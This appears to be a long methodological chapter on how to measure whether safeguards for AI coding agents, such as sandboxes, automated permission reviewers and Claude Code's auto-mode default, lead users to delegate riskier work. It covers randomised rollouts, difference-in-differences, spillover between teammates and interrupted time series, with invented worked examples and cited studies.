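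The company finalizes the list of eligible users and draws the first group from it at random. If managers choose who goes first, they may pick the most careful teams, or the ones with the riskiest work.

Before the release, the company records several weeks of each user's behaviour as a baseline. If the correlation between a user's earlier and later behaviour is 0.7, adjusting for the baseline in a regression cuts the number of users needed by about half. Subtracting the baseline instead cuts the number by 40 percent, but if the correlation is only 0.3, subtraction requires 40 percent more users than ignoring the baseline.

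When the company extends the safeguard to the remaining users, it can leave out a small random group, called a holdout, to measure changes that take longer to appear. A small holdout makes the estimate less precise. Holding out 10 percent of users instead of half makes the confidence interval about 1.7 times as wide.

The analyst compares everyone assigned to the safeguard with everyone assigned to wait, including people who switched the safeguard off. Suppose the safeguard is a sandbox, and irreversible actions make up 0.5 percent of what 80 percent of users delegate and 2 percent of what the other 20 percent delegate, so the average across users is 0.8 percent. The riskier users turn the sandbox off because it blocks their work. If the analyst drops them, the sandbox group averages 0.5 percent and the waiting group 0.8 percent. The sandbox appears to have made people more cautious, although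 nobody changed what they delegated.

The company also sets the length of the study in advance. Testing the data at ten evenly spaced points and stopping at the first significant result raises the chance of a false positive from 5 percent to about 19 percent. The study should cover whole weeks, because people work differently at weekends, and run long enough for users to start relying on the safeguard.

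### The ethics of withholding a safeguard

People in the waiting group go without protection that the company could have given them. In the earlier offset example, the safeguard reduced harm from 6.4 to 2.85 cases per 100,000 actions, even after users took more risk. If 1,000 developers wait and each runs 500 agent actions a month, each month of delay leads to about 18 harms that the safeguard would have prevented. Some of the victims may be outsiders who never agreed to take part in a study, such as customers whose records the agent deletes.

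One argument for withholding a safeguard is that nobody yet knows whether it helps. The weaker safeguard in the offset example increased total harm, so giving it to everyone at once would have been worse than testing it on half the users. This argument is much less convincing when there is already good evidence that the safeguard works. A more practical argument is that companies often release features gradually anyway, to catch bugs and avoid overloading their support staff. Some users then have to wait, and a random draw is a fair way to choose them.

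Short delays reduce the problem. In the example, a four-week delay results in about 18 additional harms, and a six-month delay in about 107. The company can also withhold the safeguard from fewer people, keep existing protections on, and set a rule in advance for ending the study if a severe harm occurs. It can give the safeguard immediately to users with the most dangerous access, but then the results will not apply to them.

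If the rollout delay is only four weeks but users take three months to relax, the study will underestimate risk compensation, and no comparison group will remain once everyone has the safeguard. A small, longer holdout is a reasonable compromise when the harms are mild, but it is hard to justify when they are severe.

### Deriving difference-in-differences

Many companies have already released a safeguard to some customers without randomising. Suppose the analyst wants to know its effect on the irreversibility mix of the customers who received it. This effect is the difference between two averages after the launch:

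Effect = treated group with the safeguard − treated group without the safeguard

The second average is the counterfactual, which the analyst estimates with the parallel-trends assumption. This holds that, without the safeguard, the treated group would have changed by as much as the comparison group did:

Counterfactual = treated before + (comparison after − comparison before)

Putting this into the first equation gives the difference-in-differences estimate:

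Effect = (treated after − treated before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

Here is an invented example:

| Irreversible share of actions | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users with the safeguard | 0.80% | 1.30% | +0.50 points |
| Users without it | 0.80% | 0.90% | +0.10 points |
| Difference-in-differences | | | +0.40 points |

The estimated effect is 0.40 percentage points, or 400 extra irreversible actions per 100,000. This matches the rise from 800 to 1,200 in the offset calculation, which left out the 100 extra actions that would have happened without the safeguard. Adding those 100 to both figures, for 900 without the safeguard and 1,300 with it, lowers the offset share only slightly, from 26 to 24 percent. An analyst who ignored the comparison group and attributed the whole rise from 800 to 1,300 to the safeguard would report 31 percent.

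The two groups do not need to start at the same level, but the estimate is harder to trust when they don't. Suppose the treated group had started at 1.60 percent and ended at 1.80 percent, while the comparison group again went from 0.80 to 0.90 percent. The treated group rose by 0.20 percentage points and the comparison group by 0.10, so the safeguard appears to have added 0.10 points. But the relative increase was 12.5 percent in both groups, and on that scale the safeguard appears to have had no effect. Trends can be parallel on one scale and not on the other, so the analyst should choose the scale before seeing the results and explain the choice.

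The estimate also requires that users did not change their behaviour before the launch because they knew the safeguard was coming, and that the safeguard did not affect the comparison group. It fails if another change reaches only one group, such as a new model that only treated customers can use.

### Checking the trends before the launch

Nobody can observe whether the trends would have stayed parallel after the launch, but an analyst can check whether they were parallel before it. An event-study plot shows the gap between the two groups in each month, relative to the gap in the last month before the launch. For a June launch, the plot might show these invented gaps:

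| | February | March | April | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap relative to May (points) | −0.03 | +0.02 | 0.00 | 0 (reference) | +0.40 |

The gaps before June are small and show no clear direction, which supports the assumption but does not prove it, because the trends could still diverge in June for another reason. Imprecise estimates can also make a slow drift look flat. If each confidence interval extends 0.10 points in both directions, the analyst could easily miss a drift of 0.03 points a month, which would add 0.18 points to the estimate by six months after the launch.

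Rambachan and Roth (2023), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, show how to calculate how much such a drift could change the estimate. The analyst allows for departures from parallel trends after the launch, but assumes that any departure is at most some multiple of the largest one before it. In the example, the largest month-to-month movement before the launch is 0.05 points, from February to March. If the June departure could be equally large, the effect lies between 0.35 and 0.45 points, before allowing for chance. The departure would have to be eight times as large to explain the whole estimate. The range widens in later months because departures can accumulate. They also offer a version for groups that were already drifting apart, which limits how sharply the drift can change from one month to the next.

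Anticipation can distort the last months of the baseline. Some users might hear about a sandbox in May and postpone a risky database migration until it launches. If this lowers the treated group's May figure from 0.80 to 0.70 percent, the estimated effect rises from 0.40 to 0.50 percentage points. The analyst should end the baseline before the announcement, not just before the launch. Postponed work can also inflate the figures for the first weeks after the launch, so an effect that soon fades may reflect a change in when people take risks rather than how much risk they take.

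### When groups start at different times

Rollouts often have several start dates, which analysts have commonly handled with a two-way fixed-effects regression. The regression includes a term for each user, to remove lasting differences between users, and a term for each month, to remove changes that affect everyone. A single coefficient estimates the safeguard's effect. This is the same as difference-in-differences when there are two groups and one start date, but with several start dates the estimate can be wrong and even have the wrong sign.

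In another invented example, two groups of equal size receive a safeguard a month apart. It raises the irreversible share by 0.10 points in the first month and by 0.40 points in the second, as users come to rely on it. Nothing else changes.

| | May | June | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early group (starts in June) | 0.80% | 0.90% | 1.20% |
| Late group (starts in July) | 0.80% | 0.80% | 0.90% |

In these data, the safeguard increased risky delegation in every month that either group had it, by an average of 0.20 points. The regression coefficient is −0.05 points, which would make it seem that the safeguard made users slightly more cautious. This coefficient is the average of two comparisons. In June, risky delegation rises by 0.10 points in the early group and stays the same in the late group, which correctly gives 0.10. In July, the late group receives the safeguard, and the regression uses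 the early group for comparison. Risky delegation rises by 0.10 points in the late group and 0.30 in the early group, which gives −0.20.

The July comparison fails because the early group is still responding to its own safeguard. Users probably need time to learn how far they can rely on a safeguard, so risk compensation is likely to grow. The regression would have been correct if the full effect had appeared immediately and stayed constant.

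Callaway and Sant'Anna (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, avoid the problem by never using a group that already has the treatment for comparison. Their method estimates a separate effect for each group g in each month t:

Effect(g, t) = change in group g from the month before its launch to month t − change over the same months among users who do not yet have the safeguard

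For the early group in June, this gives an effect of 0.10 points. By July everyone has the safeguard, so the method cannot estimate an effect for that month without a holdout. If the holdout's share stayed at 0.80 percent, the July effects would be 0.40 points for the early group and 0.10 for the late group. The analyst could then average the effects by time since launch, which would show the growth from 0.10 to 0.40.

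The method can also adjust for customers' characteristics before the launch, such as how much they used the agent. Parallel trends then need to hold only between customers with similar characteristics. If users could have anticipated the launch, the analyst can move the baseline to an earlier month.

### A study of coding-agent adoption

Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, applied a staggered design to open-source projects on GitHub. They dated a project's adoption of a coding agent to the first month with a pull request they could attribute to one, using signs such as branch names and author accounts. They checked pull requests from January 2024 to November 2025 and kept only adopters with at least 10 agent pull requests.

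Their sample contained 401 "agent-first" projects, which showed no sign of AI tools built into a code editor, and 117 "IDE-first" projects, which had used such tools before. They matched these with 606 and 73 comparison projects, respectively, that used the same programming language and had similar past activity. To avoid the fixed-effects problem, they used an estimator by Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess. It calculates project and month effects only from untreated observations, predicts what each adopter would have done without an agent, and averages the differences between actual and predicted outcomes.

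| Change after adoption | Agent-first projects | IDE-first projects |
|---|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of changes) per month | +36% | +3% (not significant) |
| Lines of code added | +77% | −6% (not significant) |
| Warnings from automated code checks | +18% | +19% (not significant) |
| Cognitive complexity (how hard the code is to follow) | +35% | +43% |

Complexity in the IDE-first projects was already significantly higher than expected two months before the first agent pull request. Agarwal and colleagues found no sustained trend before adoption, but they considered such isolated differences concerning. Commits in agent-first projects rose by about 111 percent in the month of adoption, but developers may be more likely to try an agent in a month when they are already busy, and matching on past activity would not remove that effect. The requirement of 10 agent pull requests also excludes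 projects that tried an agent and soon gave it up.

*A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a second analysis of these projects that compares those with and without saved configuration files for their AI tools, such as coding rules for the agent to follow. Among agent-first projects, complexity rose by 27 percent in those with such files and by 53 percent in those without. The difference between the two estimates is only about 1.3 standard errors, so it is weak evidence that the files protect code quality. That figure is approximate because it treats the estimates as independent, although they share a comparison group.

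The files also come from a November 2025 snapshot, taken after most projects had adopted agents, so some teams may have added rules after adopting agents, perhaps because an agent had caused trouble. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues therefore present the difference as a hypothesis to test. A study of safeguards should define its groups by the settings users had before the launch, since their later settings may be part of their response to it.

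Both analyses measure what happens to code when a project adopts an agent. With suitable logs, an analyst could use the same design to measure whether people delegate riskier work after a safeguard is introduced, which neither analysis does.

### Using a changed default as an encouragement

A company that is unwilling to withhold a safeguard from anyone, or unable to make everyone use it, can still change the default for some users and let everyone choose. The new default is an encouragement because it makes people more likely to use the safeguard without forcing them to.

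Suppose the company changes the default at random for half its users, and 70 percent of them use an automated reviewer, compared with 20 percent of the other half. The irreversible share of requested tasks is 0.20 points higher in the group with the new default. If the default affects behaviour only by getting more people to use the reviewer, the whole difference must come from the 50 percent of users whose choice it changed:

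Effect on users who follow the default = 0.20 ÷ (0.70 − 0.20) = 0.40 points

This assumes that nobody rejects the reviewer merely because it is the default. The estimate does not apply to the 20 percent who would use the reviewer anyway, or to the 30 percent who would refuse it under either default. People who choose a safeguard themselves may respond quite differently from people who never change their settings. A company choosing a default will mostly care about the people who follow it, so the estimate is still useful.

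The announcement could break the assumption that the change affects people only if they use the reviewer. If a notice says that the reviewer catches more dangerous commands than people do, people who keep manual approval may take their own checks less seriously. Part of the 0.20 points would then come from people who never switched, and 0.40 points would be too high for those who did. The comparison between the two defaults would still correctly measure the effect of the whole change, including the notice.

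Without random assignment, the analyst can compare the groups with difference-in-differences. This requires parallel trends in both the outcome and the share of people using the safeguard.

### Claude Code's change of default

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for some plans before others. In auto mode, an automated reviewer replaces most permission prompts. The dates come from Anthropic's August announcement, its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), *Week 21* (2026) and *Permission modes*, and an unofficial Japanese list of versions, oaoage's *Claude Code の版ごとの変更点（日本語）*.

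| Date in 2026 | Change | Customers |
|---|---|---|
| March 24 | Auto mode available as a preview | Team, with Enterprise and API to follow within days |
| May 18–22 | Auto mode available | Pro |
| July 10 | Auto mode generally available | All |
| August 7 | New default announced; charge for the reviewer's extra tokens dropped | Pro, Max, Ultra and Team |
| August 14 | Auto mode becomes the default for new sessions | Pro, Max and Team |
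| Version 2.1.283, by November 12 | Auto mode becomes the default in the terminal and the VS Code editor | All plans and providers |
| November 19 | Default extended to the 4.6 series of Claude models | Customers on cloud platforms |

As of August 7, Anthropic planned to extend the default to Enterprise, API and cloud customers within about a month. Its documentation lists the version that made this change but not its release date. The Japanese list dates a later version to November 12, so the extension must have happened by then. An analyst would need the exact date because these customers can serve as a comparison group only until the extension.

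The obvious study would compare Pro, Max and Team users with Enterprise and API users before August 7 and after August 14. It would use the new default as the encouragement and the share of requested tasks that are irreversible as the outcome. Permission prompts and review times would not work as outcomes, because auto mode changes them by design. The number of agent actions would also be a risky outcome, because auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without stopping to ask questions, so Claude may do more for the same request.

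Customers on different plans may not share a trend. Many Pro and Max users are individuals who choose their own tools and can change their habits quickly. Enterprise developers often work under an administrator's rules, and their employers may take months to approve new uses. API customers include companies that run agents automatically. Summer holidays, the start of a university term or a new company policy could therefore affect one group much more than another, even if the groups looked similar in the spring.

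Anthropic's *Changelog* for version 2.1.251, released between the two default changes, records one such difference, a switch to Opus 5 as the default model for Enterprise seats to match other premium plans. If the new model led Enterprise users to delegate riskier work, the estimate would understate the response to auto mode. In the worked example, if the switch raised the comparison group's share from 0.90 to 1.00 percent, the estimated effect would fall from 0.40 to 0.30 percentage points.

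The comparison group had also been able to use auto mode for months, and from August 7 Enterprise administrators could make it their organisation's default. This reduces the difference in use between the groups, making the estimate less precise. Recent adopters in the comparison group could also still be changing their behaviour, creating the same problem as the early group in the fixed-effects example.

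Some users on the August plans did not receive the new default. Those who had set a different default kept it unless they accepted a one-time offer to switch. The change also required a recent version of the program, and until Anthropic fixed a bug, some new installations started their first session in manual mode. The analyst should therefore group users by their plan on August 7, regardless of the mode they used.

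Any response would mostly come from people who had never chosen a default and had been approving actions by hand. Those who use a start-up command to skip all checks would keep doing so. The study would therefore estimate the effect of replacing permission prompts with an automated reviewer, and would provide little evidence about users who go from no checks to automated review.

On the day of the announcement, Anthropic also stopped charging the August plans for the reviewer's extra tokens. Users could then get more work out of the same subscription, and might have delegated more of everything for that reason alone. Starting the baseline comparison before August 7 avoids anticipation effects, but it cannot separate the effect of the new default from that of the lower cost.

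The change is a weak natural experiment, even with perfect logs from millions of users, because Anthropic assigned the default by plan and there are only a few plans. A shock to one plan affects all its users at once, so treating each user as an independent observation would make the confidence interval far too narrow. A small difference between plans would not be persuasive, but a large, sudden jump in risky requests on all the August plans would be fairly persuasive if Enterprise and API users showed a similar jump when their default changed.

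A company that uses Claude Code could run a better study itself. Anthropic lets customers set the starting mode for all sessions on a machine, so the company could start a random half of its developers in auto mode and the rest in manual mode. Developers could still switch, and the analyst would record how many did. Both halves would have the same plan, prices and models, and the company could choose an acceptably short delay before starting the second half in auto mode.

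## When users on a team influence each other

The comparison in a staged rollout fails if people still waiting for the safeguard change their behaviour too, for example by copying colleagues who already have it. Statisticians call this interference, or spillover. It is a particular risk with coding agents, because developers on a team share code, settings and reviewers.

### Which way the error runs

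Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company gives a checkpoint feature to a random half of each team. Checkpoints don't remove any permission prompts, so a rise in the auto-approve rate comes from users' own choices. The rate starts at 30 percent. It rises by 6 points among people with checkpoints and by 2 points among teammates without them, who copy their colleagues' settings. Comparing the two groups gives an effect of 4 points, which is too low because the feature caused the 2-point rise as well. Adding more users would make this estimate more precise without correcting it, and difference-in-differences would also give 4 points.

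Spillover can also make the effect look too large. Suppose each of ten developers delegates four irreversible tasks a month. Five of them get checkpoints, and each of the other five hands one irreversible task to a colleague who has them. Developers with checkpoints now delegate five tasks each and the others delegate three, so checkpoints appear to add two irreversible tasks per person even though the team still delegates 40 in total. The gap would also widen if developers still waiting for checkpoints became more careful after watching a colleague's agent destroy something.

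Research on HIV prevention shows how hard it is to tell whether protecting some people changes how others behave. *Community-level changes in condom use and uptake of HIV pre-exposure prophylaxis* (Holt, Lea and colleagues, 2018) reports surveys of gay and bisexual men in Melbourne and Sydney as use of PrEP, a preventive drug, spread. Among men with casual partners, the share who consistently used condoms fell from 46 percent in 2013 to 31 percent in 2017. Condom use also declined among men not using PrEP, according to UNSW's *Lancet HIV paper garners international attention* (2018).

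But men who were not on PrEP and had sex without condoms made up 30 percent of the sample in 2013 and 29 percent in 2017. More men were on PrEP by 2017, so sex without condoms could still have become more common among those who weren't. Vogt quotes the researchers as saying their data "suggest but don't prove" that men not using PrEP felt safer because others used it. Each survey also recruited a new sample. Agent logs can follow the same users over time, which would at least rule out changes in who took part as an explanation.

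### How the effects spread

Users on a team can influence each other most directly through a permission file in a shared repository. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) found files associated with coding agents in 12 percent of 128,018 GitHub projects. They note that configuration files can set which actions an agent takes without asking. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) prints an example for Claude Code that allows file edits and almost any shell command without approval, but blocks web access and some sensitive files.

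If a developer with a safeguard commits a file like this, teammates who work on the project can inherit its permissions. The example file also turns on Claude Code's sandbox, so in a sandbox study it could give the safeguard to the waiting group. In a study of the automated reviewer, the file would affect the waiting group more than the treated group, because Claude Code ignores the file's broadest rules while the reviewer is on.

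This route may be uncommon. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) found explicit permissions in only 31 of 6,145 agent configuration files (0.5 percent), though it treats the figure as indicative. An analyst can check for the problem by searching the repository's history for changes to settings files. Telemetry alone is not enough because Claude Code's logs don't identify the rule that allowed an action.

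Administrators can change everyone's behaviour at once. After a month without incidents in the treated group, an administrator might loosen the default permissions for the whole company. Shared procedures can have a similar effect. According to Vorwerck, the platform engineering manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, thinks the company's standard development process is possible only because of auto mode. Engineers kept in manual mode for a study there might still have to follow a process designed for auto mode.

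Developers who share a reviewer can affect each other even if they never see each other's settings. Suppose a reviewer has ten hours a week for 40 pull requests, half from developers with the safeguard and half from the waiting group. If the developers with the safeguard submit 25 percent more, the reviewer has about 13 minutes for each request instead of 15. The waiting group's code also gets a shorter review, and more of its mistakes may get through.

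One person's agent can also change a system that others use. If it deletes a shared test database, agents across the team will fail and retry, and some of the damage will appear in the waiting group's logs. Some users guard against this. Vorwerck interviewed an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who returns to manual review when the agent's work touches other teams, and one at Gusto who does so for production systems. Anthropic chose these customers for a promotional article, so they may not be typical.

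### Evidence on copying colleagues

The closest evidence on copied habits is about who starts using an agent. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied Microsoft software engineers who could start using Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line agent, between January 5 and April 29, 2026. For each week, the researchers recorded which of an engineer's colleagues had used it in the previous 14 days. They adjusted for the week and for the engineer's division, seniority, tenure, and earlier coding activity and Copilot use.

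Engineers had 216 percent higher odds of first using the tool when more than a quarter of the colleagues under the same skip-level manager (their manager's manager) used it than when none did. The odds were 82 percent higher when their own manager used it, and 54 percent higher when at least a quarter of their regular code-review partners did. The odds of continued use were also higher, but the difference was smaller for colleagues under the same skip-level manager (66 percent) and for the engineer's own manager (22 percent).

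Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If an engineer with no such colleagues had a 2 percent chance of starting in a given week, 216 percent higher odds would raise that chance to about 6 percent.

Murphy-Hill and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate influence from similarity. Engineers may start using a tool because their colleagues did, or people who like new tools may work together. A demonstration for one department could also lead many of its engineers to start in the same week. All three researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub. Starting to use a tool is also different from taking more risks with it, so the percentages can't be used to predict how far permission habits spread.

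An experiment with another Microsoft product found much weaker signs of peer influence. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, studied 7,137 workers at 66 large firms, half of whom were randomly given Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for email, documents and meetings. Among workers given Copilot, the predicted share of weeks in which they used it was only 0.65 percentage points higher if 12 percent of their close coworkers had a licence (the median) than if none did. Copilot's effects on work habits did not differ significantly between workers with many and few licensed coworkers.

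Dillon and colleagues did not randomise the share of coworkers with licences. Even in the group with more licensed coworkers, the average share was only 37 percent, so the study may have been unable to detect team effects. A coworker who has a licence is also a weaker influence than one who visibly uses the tool.

### Randomising whole teams

If everyone on a team gets the safeguard at the same time, teammates stay in the same experimental group. Microsoft describes randomising clusters of users as a common solution when a feature affects people's collaborators. A vendor can go further and randomise whole customers, such as companies, government agencies and schools, which Microsoft calls "tenants". Randomising whole customers also deals with defaults set by administrators, which comparing teams at one company does not.

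The disadvantage is that teammates behave alike, so ten people on one team provide less information than ten people on separate teams. Let ρ be the correlation between two members of the same team and σ² the variance between individuals. The average for a team of m people then has a variance of:

σ² ÷ m × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Without correlation, the variance would be σ² ÷ m. The expression in brackets is therefore the sample-size penalty, the factor by which the number of users has to grow to keep the same precision. For teams of 10 with a correlation of 0.2, the penalty is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so a study that needed 2,000 individually randomised users would need 5,600 users in 560 teams.

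Adding teams helps much more than adding people to each team. If the correlation between teammates is 0.2, a team of 10 provides as much information as 3.6 independent users, and a team of 50 provides as much as 4.6. At that correlation, a team of any size provides no more information than five independent users.

With a penalty of 2.8, an analyst who randomises teams but treats users as independent would get a "significant" result for a safeguard with no effect about 24 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

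The team can estimate ρ from logs collected before the launch. Randomising whole companies can require far more users than randomising individuals. In the trial by Dillon and colleagues, a worker's firm explained about 26 percent of the variation in how often people used Copilot, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.25. If risk-taking were equally correlated within firms, randomising firms with 100 users each would take about 26 times as many users as randomising individuals. Adjusting for each firm's earlier behaviour should reduce the number of users needed.

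### Varying the share of each team that is treated

Randomising teams reduces spillover but doesn't show how large it is. A two-stage design measures it directly. The company first randomly assigns each team a share of members to treat, then randomly chooses which members get the safeguard. In the invented checkpoint example, the auto-approve rates might be:

| Share of the team with checkpoints | People with checkpoints | People without them |
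|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% |
| Half | 36% | 32% |
| Everyone | 38% | |

Within the half-treated teams, the difference is the same misleading 4 points as before (36 − 32). People without checkpoints approve automatically 2 points more often in half-treated teams than in untreated teams (32 − 30), which is a spillover. People with checkpoints also approve automatically 2 points more often when all their teammates have them (38 − 36). Giving checkpoints to everyone therefore raises the rate by 8 points (38 − 30), twice the difference within teams.

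*Statistical Inference and Power Analysis for Direct and Spillover Effects* (Jiang, Imai and Malani, 2020) describes a trial in India in which researchers randomly assigned 436 villages to have 90, 70 or 50 percent of the households in the study offered public health insurance. Neighbours' insurance could affect a household by replacing informal help between households or filling up the local hospital. No village had a share of zero, so the trial could measure the effect of raising the share from 50 to 90 percent, but not the full spillover compared with offering no insurance. An agent study should therefore include some teams where nobody gets the safeguard.

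Jiang and colleagues assume that people on different teams don't affect each other, and that only the number of treated teammates matters, not who they are. A shared permission file violates the second assumption, because one treated person who edits it can affect everyone's permissions more than five who never do. The company can keep the file fixed during the study, or record each change and analyse the affected projects separately.

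Two-stage designs also need many teams, because they measure spillover by comparing teams. *Identification and Estimation of Spillover Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2017) argues that randomising individuals is enough in principle, because some people will have more treated teammates than others by chance. However, if each user has a 50% chance of being treated, a user in a team of ten has only a 1 in 512 chance of having no treated teammates, which is about four people among 2,000 developers. The approach is much more practical for pairs, where half of all users would have an untreated partner.

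An analyst might test for spillover first and use the ordinary comparison if the test finds none. *Selective Randomization Inference for Interference* (2026) provides tests for the second step that account for the result of the first. The study still has to be large enough, because a small one can easily miss a spillover of 2 points.

### Defining exposure and choosing the boundary

To measure spillover, an analyst has to define who counts as exposed. Murphy-Hill and colleagues used three definitions and found increases in odds ranging from 54 to 216 percent, so someone who chose a definition after seeing the results could make peer influence look modest or very strong. The analyst should choose one main definition before the launch, such as the share of a developer's review partners who have the safeguard. The list of partners should also come from records that predate the launch. Otherwise,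 if the safeguard changes who reviews whose code, it will also change who counts as exposed.

The same records can help decide which groups to randomise when people belong to several teams. Viviano, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Causal clustering*, show that the largest possible bias from spillover between groups is:

Bias = φ × b

Here φ is the largest change that spillover could cause when all of someone's contacts get the safeguard, and b is the average share of people's contacts who are outside their own group. In the checkpoint example, φ is 4 points. If a quarter of a typical developer's contacts are outside the team, randomising teams reduces the bias from 4 points to 1. Randomising larger groups reduces the bias further but leaves fewer independent units.

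Viviano and colleagues choose the grouping with the smallest worst-case mean squared error (variance plus squared bias). The table below applies the same idea to the checkpoint example, using the sample-size penalty for the variance. It assumes that users' auto-approve rates have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points and a correlation of 0.2 within teams and 0.1 within departments. The last three columns give the square root of the mean squared error, in percentage points.

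| Unit randomised | Contacts outside the unit | Bias | Sample-size penalty | Error with 200 users | Error with 2,000 users | Error with 20,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 100% | 4.0 | 1.0 | 5.8 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| Team of 10 | 25% | 1.0 | 2.8 | 7.2 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Department of 50 | 5% | 0.2 | 5.9 | 10.3 | 3.3 | 1.0 |

With 200 users, randomising individuals gives the smallest error, although all three errors are large compared with the true effect of 8 points. Randomising teams gives the smallest error with 2,000 users, and randomising departments does with 20,000, because random error shrinks as the study grows while the bias stays the same. Viviano and colleagues found that on Facebook, which has a very large number of users, a spillover of 0.3 percentage points would justify randomising clusters for a yes-or-no outcome.

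A company can divide users into groups by linking people who work in the same repositories or review each other's code, then looking for clusters with few links between them. The organisation chart is often a poor guide to these groups. People who share a permission file should be in the same group, even if they have different managers, because the file can affect all of them at once.

Some people will still connect several groups, such as a platform engineer who reviews code for the whole company. The analyst can assign each of them to the group where they did most of their work before the launch, then repeat the analysis without them to see whether the result changes. Leaving them out doesn't stop them from influencing others, so the company may also want to delay the safeguard for the few people with the most connections. The analyst should keep anyone who changes teams during the study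 in their original group, since the safeguard may have influenced the move.

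## When every user gets the safeguard on the same day

A company may release a safeguard to every user at once, perhaps because it closes a serious gap or because managers don't want anyone to wait. No users then remain without the safeguard, so the analyst has to estimate the counterfactual from users' earlier behaviour or from records that the launch did not affect. By contrast, Anthropic's change of default in August 2026 left some plans on the old setting for a while.

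### Extending the old trend

An interrupted time series analysis fits a trend to regular measurements from before the launch, extends it past the launch and compares it with what happened. Suppose users make 50 new permission grants per 1,000 sessions in week 0, and the rate rises by 1 each week. The trend projects 70 grants in week 20, but the company launches a sandbox that week and users make 76. If nothing else changed that week, the sandbox seems to have added 6 grants per 1,000 sessions. An analyst who compared the 76 with the average of the earlier weeks would report a rise of 16.5, most of which comes from the existing trend.

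The usual regression separates the trend from the launch:

Grants in week t = β₀ + β₁t + β₂X + β₃X(t − 20) + error

X is 0 before the launch and 1 from week 20 onwards.

| Coefficient | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| β₀ | Starting level, in week 0 | 50 |
| β₁ | Weekly trend before the launch | +1 |
| β₂ | Jump at launch | +6 |
| β₃ | Change in the weekly trend after the launch | +0.5 |

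The last value assumes that grants rise by 1.5 a week after the launch. In week 30, users make 91 grants, compared with a projected 80, so the estimated effect grows from 6 to 11. Researchers should therefore report which week an estimate refers to.

The jump equals β₂ only because the last term counts weeks from the launch. *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016) counts from the start of the study instead. *Interpretation of coefficients in segmented regression for interrupted time series analyses* (Wang, Nonzee and colleagues, 2025) shows that both versions produce the same fitted lines. In the second version, however, the jump is β₂ + 20β₃. In the example, β₂ would then be −4, and an analyst who mistook it for the jump would report that the sandbox had made users more cautious. *Design and statistical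 analysis reporting among interrupted time series studies* reports this mistake in 15 of the 60 studies of medicine use that published their regression and explained its coefficients.

A straight line can project a share beyond 100 percent. If the auto-approve rate starts at 70 percent and rises by 2 points a week, the line passes 100 percent after week 15, and every later rate will look like a fall compared with the projection. *Proportion Outcomes in Interrupted Time Series Analysis* (Linden, 2026) reanalysed the weekly share of surgical patients at a Kenyan hospital who received antibiotics shortly before their operation. A linear model produced six fitted values below zero. Linden then used fractional logistic regression, which keeps the fitted share between 0 and 100 percent and can handle weeks when the observed share is exactly 0 or 100 percent.

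### Too few weeks, and weeks that resemble each other

Suppose the weekly number of grants varies around its trend with a standard deviation of 3. The 76 in week 20 is then weak evidence on its own, with a 95 percent confidence interval for the jump of about −1 to 13. If the analyst waits until there are 20 weeks of data from after the launch, the precision depends heavily on how many weeks came before it:

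| Weeks before launch | Interval for the jump (estimate 6) | Interval for the change in trend (estimate 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −2 to 14 | −2.3 to 3.3 |
| 10 | 1 to 11 | −0.2 to 1.2 |
| 20 | 2 to 10 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| 52 | 3 to 9 | 0.3 to 0.7 |

*The performance of interrupted time series designs* notes that estimating a slope requires at least two measurements before the intervention and two after. The table suggests that a useful estimate needs many more. But older data help only if the old trend still applies. A year of agent logs may cover several models and redesigns. Lopez Bernal and colleagues recommend checking for such changes before using the earlier data.

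Adding users makes each weekly figure more precise, but it doesn't make up for missing weeks, because an outage or a popular blog post can affect everyone's behaviour in the same week.

The intervals above also assume that errors in different weeks are independent. But a big project might raise grants for several weeks in a row, which would make the errors correlated over time (autocorrelation). If the correlation is 0.5 between neighbouring weeks and fades steadily as weeks get further apart, the standard error of the jump in the 20-week case is about 1.5 times as large. The interval, which was 2 to 10, becomes roughly 0 to 12. If the sandbox had no effect, an analyst who ignored the correlation would still find a "significant" jump about 20 percent of the time.

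A graph may not reveal autocorrelation. In a series on opioid prescribing, Linden found a correlation of 0.26 between neighbouring months, yet the fitted lines looked much the same with and without a correction. An analyst should therefore test the errors left over after fitting the regression, include any correlation in the model, and test again. Many published studies skip this step. In a review Linden cites, researchers had acknowledged autocorrelation for 63 percent of series and reported its size for 1 percent.

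### Seasons and slow uptake

If a company launches a sandbox in mid-December, many developers will be away for holidays in the next few weeks. Those still working may be dealing with emergencies, which require unusual permissions. With several years of data, an analyst can estimate the usual seasonal pattern and remove it. Lopez Bernal and colleagues do this with 59 months of data on Italy's 2005 ban on smoking in indoor public places. After the adjustment, the estimated fall in hospital admissions for acute coronary events was still about 11 percent.

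Few agent products have comparable records that go back that far. If the data cover only one spring before a launch and one summer after it, no regression can separate the effect of summer from the effect of the safeguard.

A safeguard may also have no clear launch date. Cursor rolled out its sandbox over three months, and by February 2026 a third of requests on supported platforms ran in it (Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland, 2026, *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*). If a sandbox adds 6 grants per 1,000 sessions where it is on, and a third of sessions use it, the overall figure rises by only 2 per 1,000. The analyst can leave out the rollout period or model it as a gradual rise, but should choose in advance. Lopez Bernal and colleagues warn that choosing the shape of the effect from the outcome data makes a chance result more likely.

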